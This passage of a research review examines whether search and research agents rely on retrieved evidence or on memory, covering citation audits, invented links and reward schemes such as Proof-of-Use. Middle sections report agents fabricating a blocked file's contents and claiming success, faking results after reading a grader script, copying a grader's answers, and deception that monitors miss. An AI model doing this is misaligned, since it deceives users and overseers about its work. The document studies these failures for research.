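Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, tested agents in their own search loop. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Search-R1 method and compared it with the starting model, using the same search tool for both. They counted a right answer as supported if any passage the agent retrieved contained the reference answer.

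Across seven question sets, the supported share of correct answers was 75.0% before training and 76.9% after, so there was no general shift towards memory. The averages across these sets imply that, under lenient scoring, the share of questions answered correctly rose from about 32% to 39%, and that supported answers made up more than four fifths of this gain.

On two sets of multi-step questions, however, the supported share fell, from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle. After training, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 28.0% of the Bamboogle questions but retrieved a passage containing the answer for only 19.2%. It therefore answered at least 8.8% of the questions correctly without retrieving a passage that contained the answer. Before training, it had retrieved such a passage for 35.2% of the questions, but its answers were less accurate.

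The Bamboogle result calls for caution because the set has only 125 questions, and 8.8% of that is only 11 questions. MuSiQue is about 19 times larger, so it is better evidence, although the fall there was smaller. The measure is also indirect, because an agent can retrieve the answer and ignore it, or work out an answer that doesn't appear word for word in any of its passages.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the way GRPO gives every token in a rollout equal credit. When an agent finds the right passage but then answers wrongly, training discourages the successful search along with the mistake. In their run, 38% to 51% of the tokens in searches leading up to the first passage with the answer belonged to rollouts that ended in a wrong answer.

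Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to increase reliance on memory for some questions, even if not on average. That is closer to tool-call hacking than anything in the planted-text tests, but it concerns answers, not citations. To connect the two, someone would have to run a planted-text test inside the search loop before and after training.

### What triggers a citation inside a model

The method that van Dort and Heuss used on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one, is called activation patching. They scored each patch as

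score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how much the model prefers opening a citation bracket to ending the sentence in the corresponding run. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

No single component controlled citations. Disrupting one attention head (a small unit that moves information between positions in the text) removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head usually recovered only 10–30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model cites only when several conditions hold together. One is a name match between the question and the document, which they call a shallow cue.

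They then strengthened the components they had found by 20%, which restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the accuracy of the answers. Weakening a stricter selection of these components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. Since citations can change this much while accuracy stays nearly the same, answering and citing are probably at least partly separate processes.

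Strengthening the components across the whole question set produced more correct citations, but also slightly more citations of irrelevant documents. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, and they do not reliably reflect whether a document was useful. On HotpotQA, where each question came with several documents, strengthening them also raised the share of right answers from 55% to 64%, which is harder to explain if the model cites and answers through separate mechanisms. The study did not map the circuit that produces the answer, so how much the two overlap is unknown.

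Their experiment also can't show that the name match is as shallow as they suggest. The irrelevant documents were random sentences of the same form about other subjects, so when the question was about the capital of Uganda, only the document with the answer named Uganda. Matching the name was therefore a sound way to recognise the right document. A better test would include a document saying that Uganda exports coffee, which shares the name but does not contain the answer.

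Name matching may partly explain the planted-text results. The Nixon passage contained the answer's words but presumably not the name from the question, while a relevant passage with planted words would often contain both. Command R+ cited relevant but previously uncited documents nearly five times as often as random ones. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, the baseline showed the same pattern with a smaller gap (14.0% against 10.8% on NQ and 14.8% against 7.6% on HAGRID). But a model that correctly judged each passage's subject would also favour the relevant ones. Planting the answer in passages that share only a name with the question would help to distinguish between these explanations.

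## What audits of deployed research tools can show

Deleting, editing and planting text all require control over what a model reads. An outside auditor of a deployed research tool usually sees only the finished report and its links, not which passages reached the agent's context or what the model could have written from memory. Auditors can therefore check whether a source exists and supports a claim, but not whether the claim came from that source. Some of the errors they find rule out a faithful citation, but auditors can rarely tell from these errors where the claim came from.

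### Links to pages that may never have existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links that two research agents and eight chat models with web search gave when answering the same 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They counted a link as dead if it failed to connect or returned an error, excluding errors typical of sites that block automated visitors. They then looked for a copy of each dead link's page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated, or invented, if it had none.

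The agents gave far more links per question (113 for Google's and 41 for OpenAI's) than the search models, which gave between 3 and 24. They also invented a larger share of them, 10.7% against 4.8%. Separating the results by provider changes the picture. The rows for several models pool the published results:

| Provider and system | Links | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
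| Google, two search models | 4,042 | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI, research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI, four search models | 1,421 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Anthropic, two search models | 2,376 | 8.3% | 3.1% |

(These links add up to 23,269, although the abstract gives 53,090.) Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so their average mostly reflects its results. It invented links almost three times as often as Google's search models, whereas OpenAI's agent invented them less than half as often as OpenAI's search models. The study is good evidence that Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a serious problem with links, but it doesn't show that research agents in general invent links more often than search models.

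Rao and colleagues also suggest that giving more links may go with worse ones, though they tested only three search models, too few to establish a trend. They collected 168,021 links from the models' answers to expert questions in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, of which 4.2% were dead. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of dead links, 9.4%, with only 28 links per question. The share of dead links also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology across the three models. For Claude, it reached 17.4% in healthcare.

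The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved counts as invented. This error makes the rates of invented links too high, although Rao and colleagues call those rates lower bounds.

If a link really is invented, the agent did not retrieve the page, so the citation cannot be faithful. The claim beside it may still have come from a page the agent read. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several retrieved pages into one that doesn't exist. The model may instead have written both the claim and the address from memory, and we cannot determine which happened from the link alone.

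The audit treats stale links, which point to pages that once existed, as a sign of real retrieval, because a search index can list pages that have since disappeared. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale. However, this is weak evidence of retrieval, because a model could also produce stale links by reciting addresses it saw in training. Dead links with no archived copy are more informative. OpenAI's four search models gave roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Old search results would probably have included at least a few archived pages, so many of these addresses probably did not come from a search.

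Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This helps readers, who can at least open the pages. But a model that writes a claim and then replaces its dead link with a live one is choosing a source to fit the claim, which improves the link audit without changing where the claim came from.

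### Sources that do not support the answer

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public tools on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. Four of the tools were search engines that write answers, and five were research agents. Of the questions, 168 were on debated issues, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

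The auditors used a language model to split each answer into statements and judge whether each listed source supported each statement. They could then find statements, cited or not, that none of the listed sources supported, and check whether each citation pointed to a source that supported its statement.

| Research agent | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations whose source supports the statement |
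|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The discussion of these results gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%. Even for the best agent, about one in five citations pointed to a source that did not support the statement. GPT-5 did much worse with ordinary web search than as a research agent. With web search, 58.9% of its relevant statements were unsupported and only 31.4% of its citations were accurate.

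The most extreme figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's answers averaged 30 statements with 0.2 citations each, or about six citations per answer. Of these, 58% were accurate, which makes three or four accurate citations per answer. But only about seven statements per answer were relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, most answers contained no supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements labelled irrelevant, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe as typically introductions and conclusions without facts. Copilot's figures have the same problem.

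The judge model is another source of error, since its verdicts correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 test cases). The audit also left out the sources behind about 15% of the links because they could not be opened, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall counted as unsupported. The large gap between GPT-5 and the other agents is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

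An unsupported statement might come from memory, a misreading, an inference from several pages, or a page the agent read but did not list. The last may apply to Copilot, which listed fewer than four sources per answer.

We also can't tell from a supported statement whether the model relied on memory, because a post-rationalised citation, which the model finds after it has settled on an answer, can pass the same check. GPT-5's good results may therefore reflect careful reading or a good search for pages that match answers it already had.

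The audit also found that You.com's agent left 66% of its listed sources uncited. The agent may have ignored these pages, or it may have used some of them in the answer without citing them. Listing a page also doesn't prove that the model read it.

### When search is off or broken

A developer can learn more than an outside auditor can by deliberately making the search tool fail. Suppose the tool returns only an error, and the agent still writes that its search confirmed a date. The date can't have come from a retrieved passage, so the agent's claim about its source is false even if the date is right. This test differs from evidence-blocked search, in which the agent still receives real but unhelpful pages.

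*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a benchmark of 200 simple reading, writing and searching tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, with faults such as broken tools, missing tools and incomplete inputs. In one example, a download is blocked, and the agent makes up the file's contents, saves the file and reports success to the user. This is a more serious failure than tool-call hacking, in which the agent gets a real result but does not use it. The benchmark also shows only what an agent does when a tool fails, and an agent that honestly reports an error may still ignore good results when the search works.

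Openly switching off a model's browsing is a different test, because the model has no search results to misreport. OpenAI did this for seven models, including GPT-5 and o3, on three tests of factual accuracy, and hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%. Like closed-book accuracy, these rates measure how reliable a model's memory is, but not how often the model relies on memory when it can search.

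For the GPT-5 system card, a public report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI used a monitor to check models' private reasoning for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags could well be lower in real use if deception is rarer there than in the test set.

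The 2.1% covers several kinds of deception, so it is not a rate of false claims about tools. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category: it more often chose not to cite sources when its instructions required citations. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. If so, leaving out the citation was arguably more honest than citing an irrelevant source.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar pre-release check. OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. One label, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", evidently refers to the calculator hacking found in GPT-5.1. OpenAI therefore treats at least one kind of empty tool use as deception and tests new models for it.

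A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has an advantage over an outside audit because it can flag a citation as post-rationalised when the model writes that it already has the answer and only needs a link. The monitor has much less evidence if the reasoning never mentions this.

### Shortcuts in other tool tasks

In settings other than research tools, developers and researchers can log everything an agent does and compare it with what the task required. Thaman (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The agents had to complete multi-step tasks, such as processing data or finding errors in server logs. They could run commands and edit files but had no network access or retrieval, so they were not research agents.

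The agents could solve every task honestly or take shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took none on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9%. Thaman sorted the shortcuts into six categories, and the two most common accounted for just over half of the cases.

In **sequence manipulation** (31%), the agent skips a required step and fakes its result. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report how well it performed. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that only three numbers and a model file were required, so it made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file. As in tool-call hacking, the output has the required form without the work behind it, but an agent that hacks tool calls does make the call and receives a real result.

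**Leakage (24%)** means that the agent takes the answer from information available alongside the task that it was not supposed to use. OpenAI's o3 had to filter a 50-megabyte log, but it found a file of precomputed answers belonging to the grader and copied them. This resembles answering from memory, since in both cases the right answer comes from an unintended source, but it was not tool-call hacking because o3's answer depended entirely on what a tool returned.

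Thaman's benchmark would probably miss the closest equivalent to tool-call hacking, which is running a required check and ignoring its result. The benchmark detects shortcuts from the commands an agent runs, the files it reads and changes, and discrepancies in its output. An agent that ran the check but ignored the result could leave a normal log and a correct answer.

The results support a link between reinforcement learning and reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training but then learned mainly from examples, and its reward hacking rate was only 0.6%, lower than R1-Zero's. The two models differ in all their later training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

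The rate rose for every model on harder versions of the tasks, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tool-call hacking should instead become less common as tasks get harder, since it is most likely on facts the model already knows.

The remedy doesn't transfer easily to research agents either. Thaman made the test environment stricter, partly by removing access to files such as the grader's answers. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the success rate barely changed. But a developer can't remove a research agent's access to what its model remembers.

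Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of the shortcuts had an explicit justification. A monitor like OpenAI's might catch those, but the other 28% had no such statement for it to detect.

Rates of reward hacking also depend heavily on the tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and a judge found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. Neither this figure nor Thaman's can be used to estimate how often research agents ignore their sources.

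### From retrieved pages to the report

Logs of what a research agent retrieved allow a closer comparison than a list of links does. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the research and writing stages for seven models on 24 research questions. To have complete logs, the study ran the models in its own framework over a fixed copy of English Wikipedia, so its results do not describe deployed tools. Each model divided a question into three parts, searched and read pages for each part, took notes, and then wrote the report from those notes.

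The benchmark has a hidden list of facts for each question, which Huang and colleagues call rubrics. For example, one rubric for a question about the history of dungeon-exploring video games is that the game *Rogue* inspired another called *Hack*. They checked the rubrics first against the material each model had retrieved and then against its report. They define knowledge retention as the share of facts fully covered in the retrieved material that were also fully covered in the report.

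Qwen3.8 Max had the highest retention, at 65.6%, and Qwen3.7 Plus had the lowest, at 36.4%. The other five models fell between 50.7% and 56.7%. Across all seven, 47.0% of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material were not fully covered in the reports.

A fact missing from a report does not mean that the model ignored the page. In the full benchmark, Qwen3.8 Max's searches returned about 74 pages per question and its reports averaged 2,300 words, so it had to leave out a lot.

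The 65.6% doesn't prove that the model used the pages either. Suppose the retrieved pages contain 100 of the facts on the list, and the model already knows 80 of them and includes 60 of those in its report. It would score 60% even if it ignored every page. This concern is realistic because models usually train on Wikipedia. To measure the contribution of the pages, an experimenter would also need a closed-book report on the same question, scored against the same list.

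Retention fell for facts further from the main topic. Qwen3.8 Max retained 88.1% of facts one Wikipedia link away but 45.8% of those three links away. A writer who chose the most relevant facts from the pages would produce this pattern, but so would a model writing from memory, since it is likely to remember the central facts best.

Facts that appear in the report but not in the retrieved material would be better evidence of memory. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that its reports contained some. Huang and colleagues also give each stage a breadth score, essentially a weighted average of the facts covered at each distance from the topic. Between retrieval and report, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 74.7% of the nearest facts and a smaller share of the others. If its reports had added no facts, its breadth score could hardly have kept more than 74.7% of its value. It kept 80.4%, falling from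 43.3 to 34.9.

The retrieved material therefore probably did not fully cover some facts in the reports. These facts may have come from the model's memory, but the model could also have inferred them from several pages, or the judge could have missed them in the longer retrieved text. Checking each fact against the logs would help separate these explanations.

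## Rewards that pay for using evidence

A developer who controls an agent's training can change what the agent is rewarded for. Ma and colleagues designed a method called Proof-of-Use to discourage tool-call hacking. After every tool result, their agent must declare whether the result helped and which snippets it will use. Part of the reward depends on whether that declaration changes when software alters the snippets.

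### Checking the declaration

The agent can search the web, read web pages, search a fixed document collection and query a graph of facts. All four tools return items with identifiers, so the agent cites a paragraph from a database in the same way as a web page. From the second step onward, the agent has to start each block of reasoning by writing "yes" or "no" for whether the last result was helpful, followed by the identifiers of the helpful items, or "null" if there were none.

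A step earns a **citation reward** of +1 if the declaration has valid syntax, every cited identifier occurs in the tool's output, and the verdict matches the citations ("yes" with at least one identifier, "no" with none). Otherwise it earns −1. The reward for the rollout is the average over its steps, so a rollout with one faulty declaration in five steps earns (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Software can apply these rules without evaluating the content of any snippet, so this term is a stricter kind of format reward.

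The **evidence-sensitive reward** depends on what the snippets contain. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so software can read off the probability, q, that the agent would give the verdict "yes". The software then edits the tool's output and computes the new probability, q′.

- If the verdict was "yes", the software replaces the cited snippets with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is q − q′, so it is highest when the agent's confidence collapses.
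- If the verdict was "no", the software replaces one randomly chosen snippet with text that a language model has written to look relevant to the query. The reward is q′ − q.

In the main experiments, this test covers one randomly chosen step per rollout. It takes little compute because the agent writes nothing new, and the software only recomputes the probability of a verdict the agent has already given.

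The last term scores the final answer in two ways. For **support**, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence backs the answer. For correctness, a judge compares the answer with the reference. The answer reward is

α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

with the weight α = σ(κ(τ − c)). Here c is a running average of how often the agent has recently been right, τ is a threshold, κ sets how abruptly the weight changes, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. While the agent is mostly wrong, α is high and training emphasises support. As accuracy improves, α falls and correctness takes over. Ma and colleagues chose this order because right answers are too rare early in training to guide it well.

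The total reward is the average of the citation, evidence-sensitive and answer rewards, or −1 if the rollout breaks the basic format.

### A worked case

In the Harwick Bridge example, an agent searches for the bridge's opening year, and one returned snippet gives 1931. The agent declares the result helpful, cites that snippet and answers 1931.

The declaration is valid, so the citation reward is 1. The software then replaces the snippet with a passage about bird migration, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the evidence-sensitive reward is 0.7. The judge gives the answer 1 for correctness and 0.7 for support, perhaps because the agent added a detail that isn't in the snippet. With α at 0.6, the answer reward is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, and the total is (1 + 0.7 + 0.82)/3 = 0.84.

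If the probability of "yes" had fallen only to 0.85, the evidence-sensitive reward would have been 0.05 and the total 0.62. The table compares these totals with those of two other rollouts and gives the totals for later in training, when α might be 0.1.

| Rollout | Total at α = 0.6 | Total at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, verdict responds to the edit | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Right answer, verdict barely responds | 0.62 | 0.67 |
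| Wrong answer with the same support, verdict responds | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Right answer without any search | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The ordinary reward gives the same score to two rollouts that both reach the right answer. With this reward, their scores can differ by 0.22, so training can favour the one whose verdict follows the evidence.

The third row shows a drawback. At α = 0.6, the agent gets a higher reward for a wrong answer with responsive verdicts than for a right answer without them. In this example, the right answer gets the higher reward only when α is below 0.35.

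The last row assumes that the evidence-sensitive reward is 0 when there is nothing to edit. An agent that answers directly also gets no reward for citation or support, so it has a strong incentive to search even when it could answer correctly without searching. The method therefore has to ensure that these extra searches affect the answer.

### What the reward cannot distinguish

The reward can still go to an agent that doesn't take its answer from the evidence. Imagine a second agent that already knows the bridge opened in 1931. It searches, correctly judges the snippet relevant, cites it, and then writes the year from memory. As with the first agent, replacing the snippet with text about birds lowers its relevance verdict from 0.9 to 0.2. Its citation is valid, its answer is right, and the snippet supports the answer just as well, so it also earns 0.84.

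The edit tests only the verdict. The software doesn't let the agent continue from the altered snippet, so the test can't show whether the agent would still have written 1931. An agent that read the answer in the snippet and one that remembered it get the same reward, so training strengthens reading and remembering equally.

The agent writes its verdict before it reasons, and Ma and colleagues expect the verdict to shape what follows. An agent that has just called a snippet helpful may well go on to use it. It also has to process the snippets to some extent to get the verdict right. This is plausible, but van Dort and Heuss found signs that a model's citing and answering are at least partly separate, and the same could be true of verdicts and answers.

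The edit is also easy to notice. An agent can tell that a passage about birds won't help with a question about a bridge just by looking for the name Harwick. Changing 1931 to 1958 would be a harder test, but it would have to measure the agent's answer instead of its verdict on the passage. A passage that gives an opening year is still helpful to someone who doesn't know the year, so only the answer could show whether the agent had read it.

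A developer could reward the agent for changing its answer when the snippet changes. Generating a new answer for every edit would slow training, and the agent would learn to repeat false statements. The second problem may be less harmful than it sounds, since Longpre and colleagues found that training on edited passages improved accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers.

Proof-of-Use already has a milder version of this problem. The snippet it inserts after a "no" verdict has to look relevant, but Ma and colleagues don't require it to be true. If the snippet says the Harwick Bridge opened in 1958, an agent that remembers 1931 and distrusts the snippet gets a lower reward than one that immediately calls it helpful. The term rewards recognising relevant text, whether or not the text is reliable. Training might make the agent more likely to trust unreliable web pages, but the experiments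 didn't measure this.

### Accuracy after training

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with these rewards, using questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki). Their closest comparison is DeepResearcher+, a version of DeepResearcher that they retrained with the same tools but with the usual format and answer rewards. They tested on 512 questions from each test set except Bamboogle, which is smaller.

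| Questions | Judge score: Proof-of-Use | Judge score: DeepResearcher+ | F1: Proof-of-Use | F1: DeepResearcher+ | Best F1 of any other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 50.3 | 55.9 (Search-R1) |
| 2Wiki | 78.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 61.2 | 61.2 (DeepResearcher+) |
| NQ | 67.2 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 37.9 | 45.4 (Search-R1) |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 78.4 (DeepResearcher) |
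| MuSiQue | 34.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 27.1 (DeepResearcher) |
| Bamboogle | 74.6 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 71.0 (DeepResearcher) |
| PopQA | 61.2 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.1 | 51.1 (DeepResearcher+) |

Proof-of-Use beats DeepResearcher+ on all seven sets by both measures. However, its F1 is not the best on HotpotQA, TriviaQA or Bamboogle, and its lead on NQ is only 0.1 points, so the claim that it consistently outperforms every earlier system is too strong.

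The agents also answered two sets of biomedical questions, using a search tool for medical literature that neither agent had seen in training. Proof-of-Use scored 45.6 and 48.7, against 37.1 and 42.4 for DeepResearcher+. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered Proof-of-Use's scores by 1.7 and 0.4 points, and the original DeepResearcher's by 7.1 and 4.5. These results are encouraging for tool use in an unfamiliar field. But a model answering without tools scored only 13.5 and 18.4, so memory helped little on these questions and the agents had little opportunity for tool-call hacking.

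Ma and colleagues compared training curves after changing or removing parts of the reward. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score. Keeping the balance between support and correctness constant slowed early progress and lowered the final score. Without the support reward, training was unstable and often collapsed in its later stages. They also trained a version without the evidence-sensitive reward, which would be the most relevant comparison here, but they don't discuss its results.

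### Other reasons for the gain

The Proof-of-Use agent learned from GPT-5 transcripts before reinforcement learning, while DeepResearcher+ trained from scratch. The transcripts can't explain all of the final agent's performance, since the model trained only on them scored far lower, with 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2Wiki. But they may have given reinforcement learning a better starting point. Training the same starting model with the ordinary reward would separate the effect of the transcripts from the effect of the Proof-of-Use reward.

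The judge scores may also overstate the method's performance. Its correctness reward came from a model acting as judge, so the agent may have learned to phrase answers in ways that such judges accept. Its average lead over DeepResearcher+ is 7.2 points on the judge score but 4.6 on F1, which is consistent with this. However, F1 is biased against longer answers, so the true lead could be anywhere around these figures.

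A larger problem is that Ma and colleagues treat higher accuracy as evidence that the agent relies more on what it retrieves. Better queries or better use of memory would also raise accuracy, and an agent can answer many questions in older sets like these from memory.

Only one test altered the evidence shown to the agents after training. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool result with the word "content" and compared what the agents wrote next. DeepResearcher claimed to have found the information and continued. The Proof-of-Use agent said the result was unhelpful, cited nothing and said it would try another tool.

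DeepResearcher's response is a striking failure, and the agents differ as one would hope. Ma and colleagues report the same contrast across many questions, but they show one example and give no rates. The test also closely resembles the agent's training, which rewarded it for withdrawing its "yes" when useful text was removed. Ma and colleagues compare the next step of reasoning, not the final answers, so the agent that answers 1931 from memory could also pass this test.

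### Rewarding reasoning that takes account of the results

The other approach is to read the agent's reasoning without editing anything. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2025) divides an agent's run into three transitions and defines a faithfulness measure for each. A search query should follow from the reasoning before it, the reasoning after a search should use the results, and the final answer should follow from the last block of reasoning.

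The second measure is closest to tool-call hacking. On HotpotQA, a judge model found that Search-R1's reasoning took account of the retrieved text 56% of the time. In one failure, the search returned a passage naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as a man's parents, but the agent then wrote that it had no information about Goldman's husband.

A version of Search-R1 trained with an added format reward was slightly more accurate on NQ than the ordinary version (48.8% against 48.0%), but it scored only 24% on this measure, against 69%. Zhou and colleagues read some of its transcripts and found that it often wrote its next query without discussing the documents. It may still have used them, but a reader can't follow from such reasoning how the evidence led to the answer.

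Their training method, VERITAS, adds two of the measures to Search-R1's reward:

R = 1.0 × (exact match) + 0.05 × (reasoning uses results) + 0.02 × (answer follows from reasoning)

They left out the measure for queries because existing agents already did well on it. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns between 1 and 1.07, so faithfulness counts for far less than correctness. Larger weights lowered accuracy. For the term weighted 0.05, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts, and it agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples. The term weighted 0.02 only checks whether the answer's text appears in the preceding reasoning.

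The version with only the first two terms did best. Across seven question sets, its exact-match accuracy averaged 44.7%, against 43.1% for Search-R1, and its faithfulness to results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. Accuracy varied little between training runs, as three runs with different random seeds averaged between 44.2% and 44.6%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers. Their results for the individual question sets fit that poorly:

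| Questions | Change in faithfulness to results (points) | Change in exact match (points) |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | +17.1 | +0.4 |
| PopQA | +12.4 | +1.3 |
| HotpotQA | +10.4 | +0.8 |
| Bamboogle | +9.3 | +3.1 |
| TriviaQA | +7.6 | +0.9 |
| MuSiQue | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| 2Wiki | +0.5 | +4.2 |

Accuracy rose most on 2Wiki, where faithfulness barely moved, and least on NQ, where faithfulness rose most. Larger gains in measured faithfulness therefore didn't come with larger gains in accuracy, though the reward may still have helped in some other way, such as by keeping training stable.

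The measure is also weaker than its definition. Faithful reasoning is supposed to be a valid summary of the new information or a valid deduction from it, but the judge is only told to check whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved text. An agent that writes "the results confirm that the bridge opened in 1931" would probably pass, even if it had settled on 1931 before searching. The same model supplied the reward and scored faithfulness after training, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning to write what that model scores highly.

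The timing of the faithfulness reward made a large difference. In the main runs, Zhou and colleagues introduced it only after the first pass through the training questions. When they applied it from the start, faithfulness averaged 76.6% but accuracy only 43.3%. They describe this as the agent hacking the reward. That may be right, but accuracy was still slightly above Search-R1's, and an agent that actually used its documents more could produce the same figures. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the documents and checking whether the answers changed. The evaluation after training can't do this because it used only accuracy and scores for unaltered transcripts.

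### Requiring a cited chain of facts

A more demanding approach requires the agent to document every fact on the way to the answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train agents on questions that hide the answer behind a series of clues. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, called rubrics, with placeholders for the names the agent must find.

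Suppose the question asks when a bridge opened, and the clues are that its engineer also built a lighthouse on the island where a treaty was signed. The question involves four facts: the treaty was signed on the island, the engineer built the lighthouse there, the engineer designed the bridge, and the bridge opened in a given year. A fact counts if the final response names everything in it, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the answer. The last condition stops an agent from getting credit for an unrelated engineer and lighthouse that happen to fit some of the clues.

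The rubric score is the share of facts that count, divided by the best score in the group. The reward is

R = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If one agent documents all four facts, it earns 1.0. If another guesses the bridge and documents only its opening year, it earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775. Both are right, but training now favours the first. Since the score is relative to the group, an agent that documents one fact also earns 1.0 if no other attempt does better.

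Zhang and colleagues give no reward for a wrong answer, whereas in Proof-of-Use a wrong answer can earn some. When they also gave rubric credit to wrong answers, the 4-billion-parameter agent's score on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. They attribute the drop to GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. If seven of eight attempts run out of space and score 0, a wrong answer with a few documented facts is above average, and training reinforces it. Proof-of-Use could have a similar weakness, though its questions are easier, so such groups are presumably rarer.

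The main comparison is with GRPO that rewards only right answers. With a longer search limit than in training, rubric rewards raised the 30-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp accuracy from 18.9% to 24.8%. The average gain across four benchmarks was 6.0 points for that agent and 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter agent. With the training limit, the average gains were 2.6 and 5.1 points.

With the longer limit, the larger agent trained only for right answers did worse on BrowseComp than before reinforcement learning, when it scored 20.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to guess from the last few clues without checking the rest. They also counted how many facts each version documented on BrowseComp questions that all the versions had solved, which averaged 10.1 facts each:

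| Training of the larger agent | Pages cited | Facts fully named | Named and supported | Also linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for right answers | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Rubric reward added | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Training with an ordinary reward for right answers reduced the number of supported facts from 6.2 to 5.3 even on questions the agent got right. The rubric reward reversed this decline, but the agent still documented only about half of the facts in a complete chain.

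However, the counts measure only whether the cited pages support the agent's claims, so, like any support check, they can't show whether the claims came from those pages. An agent that already remembers the engineer, the island and the bridge can search for pages about each, cite them and earn a reward of 1.0. This takes more work than finding one page to match an answer, and the agent may discover along the way that its memory was wrong. It also serves readers better than a single citation, because they can check every step. But the main experiments did not remove or alter pages after training to test whether the agent would produce the whole chain from memory.

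### Listing the necessary evidence in advance

In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward individual tool calls. Their 8-billion-parameter agent answers questions about images and can crop an image, search for similar images or search for text. It is not a deep research agent, and its reward does not involve citations, but like a deep research agent, it can also use a tool's output or ignore it.

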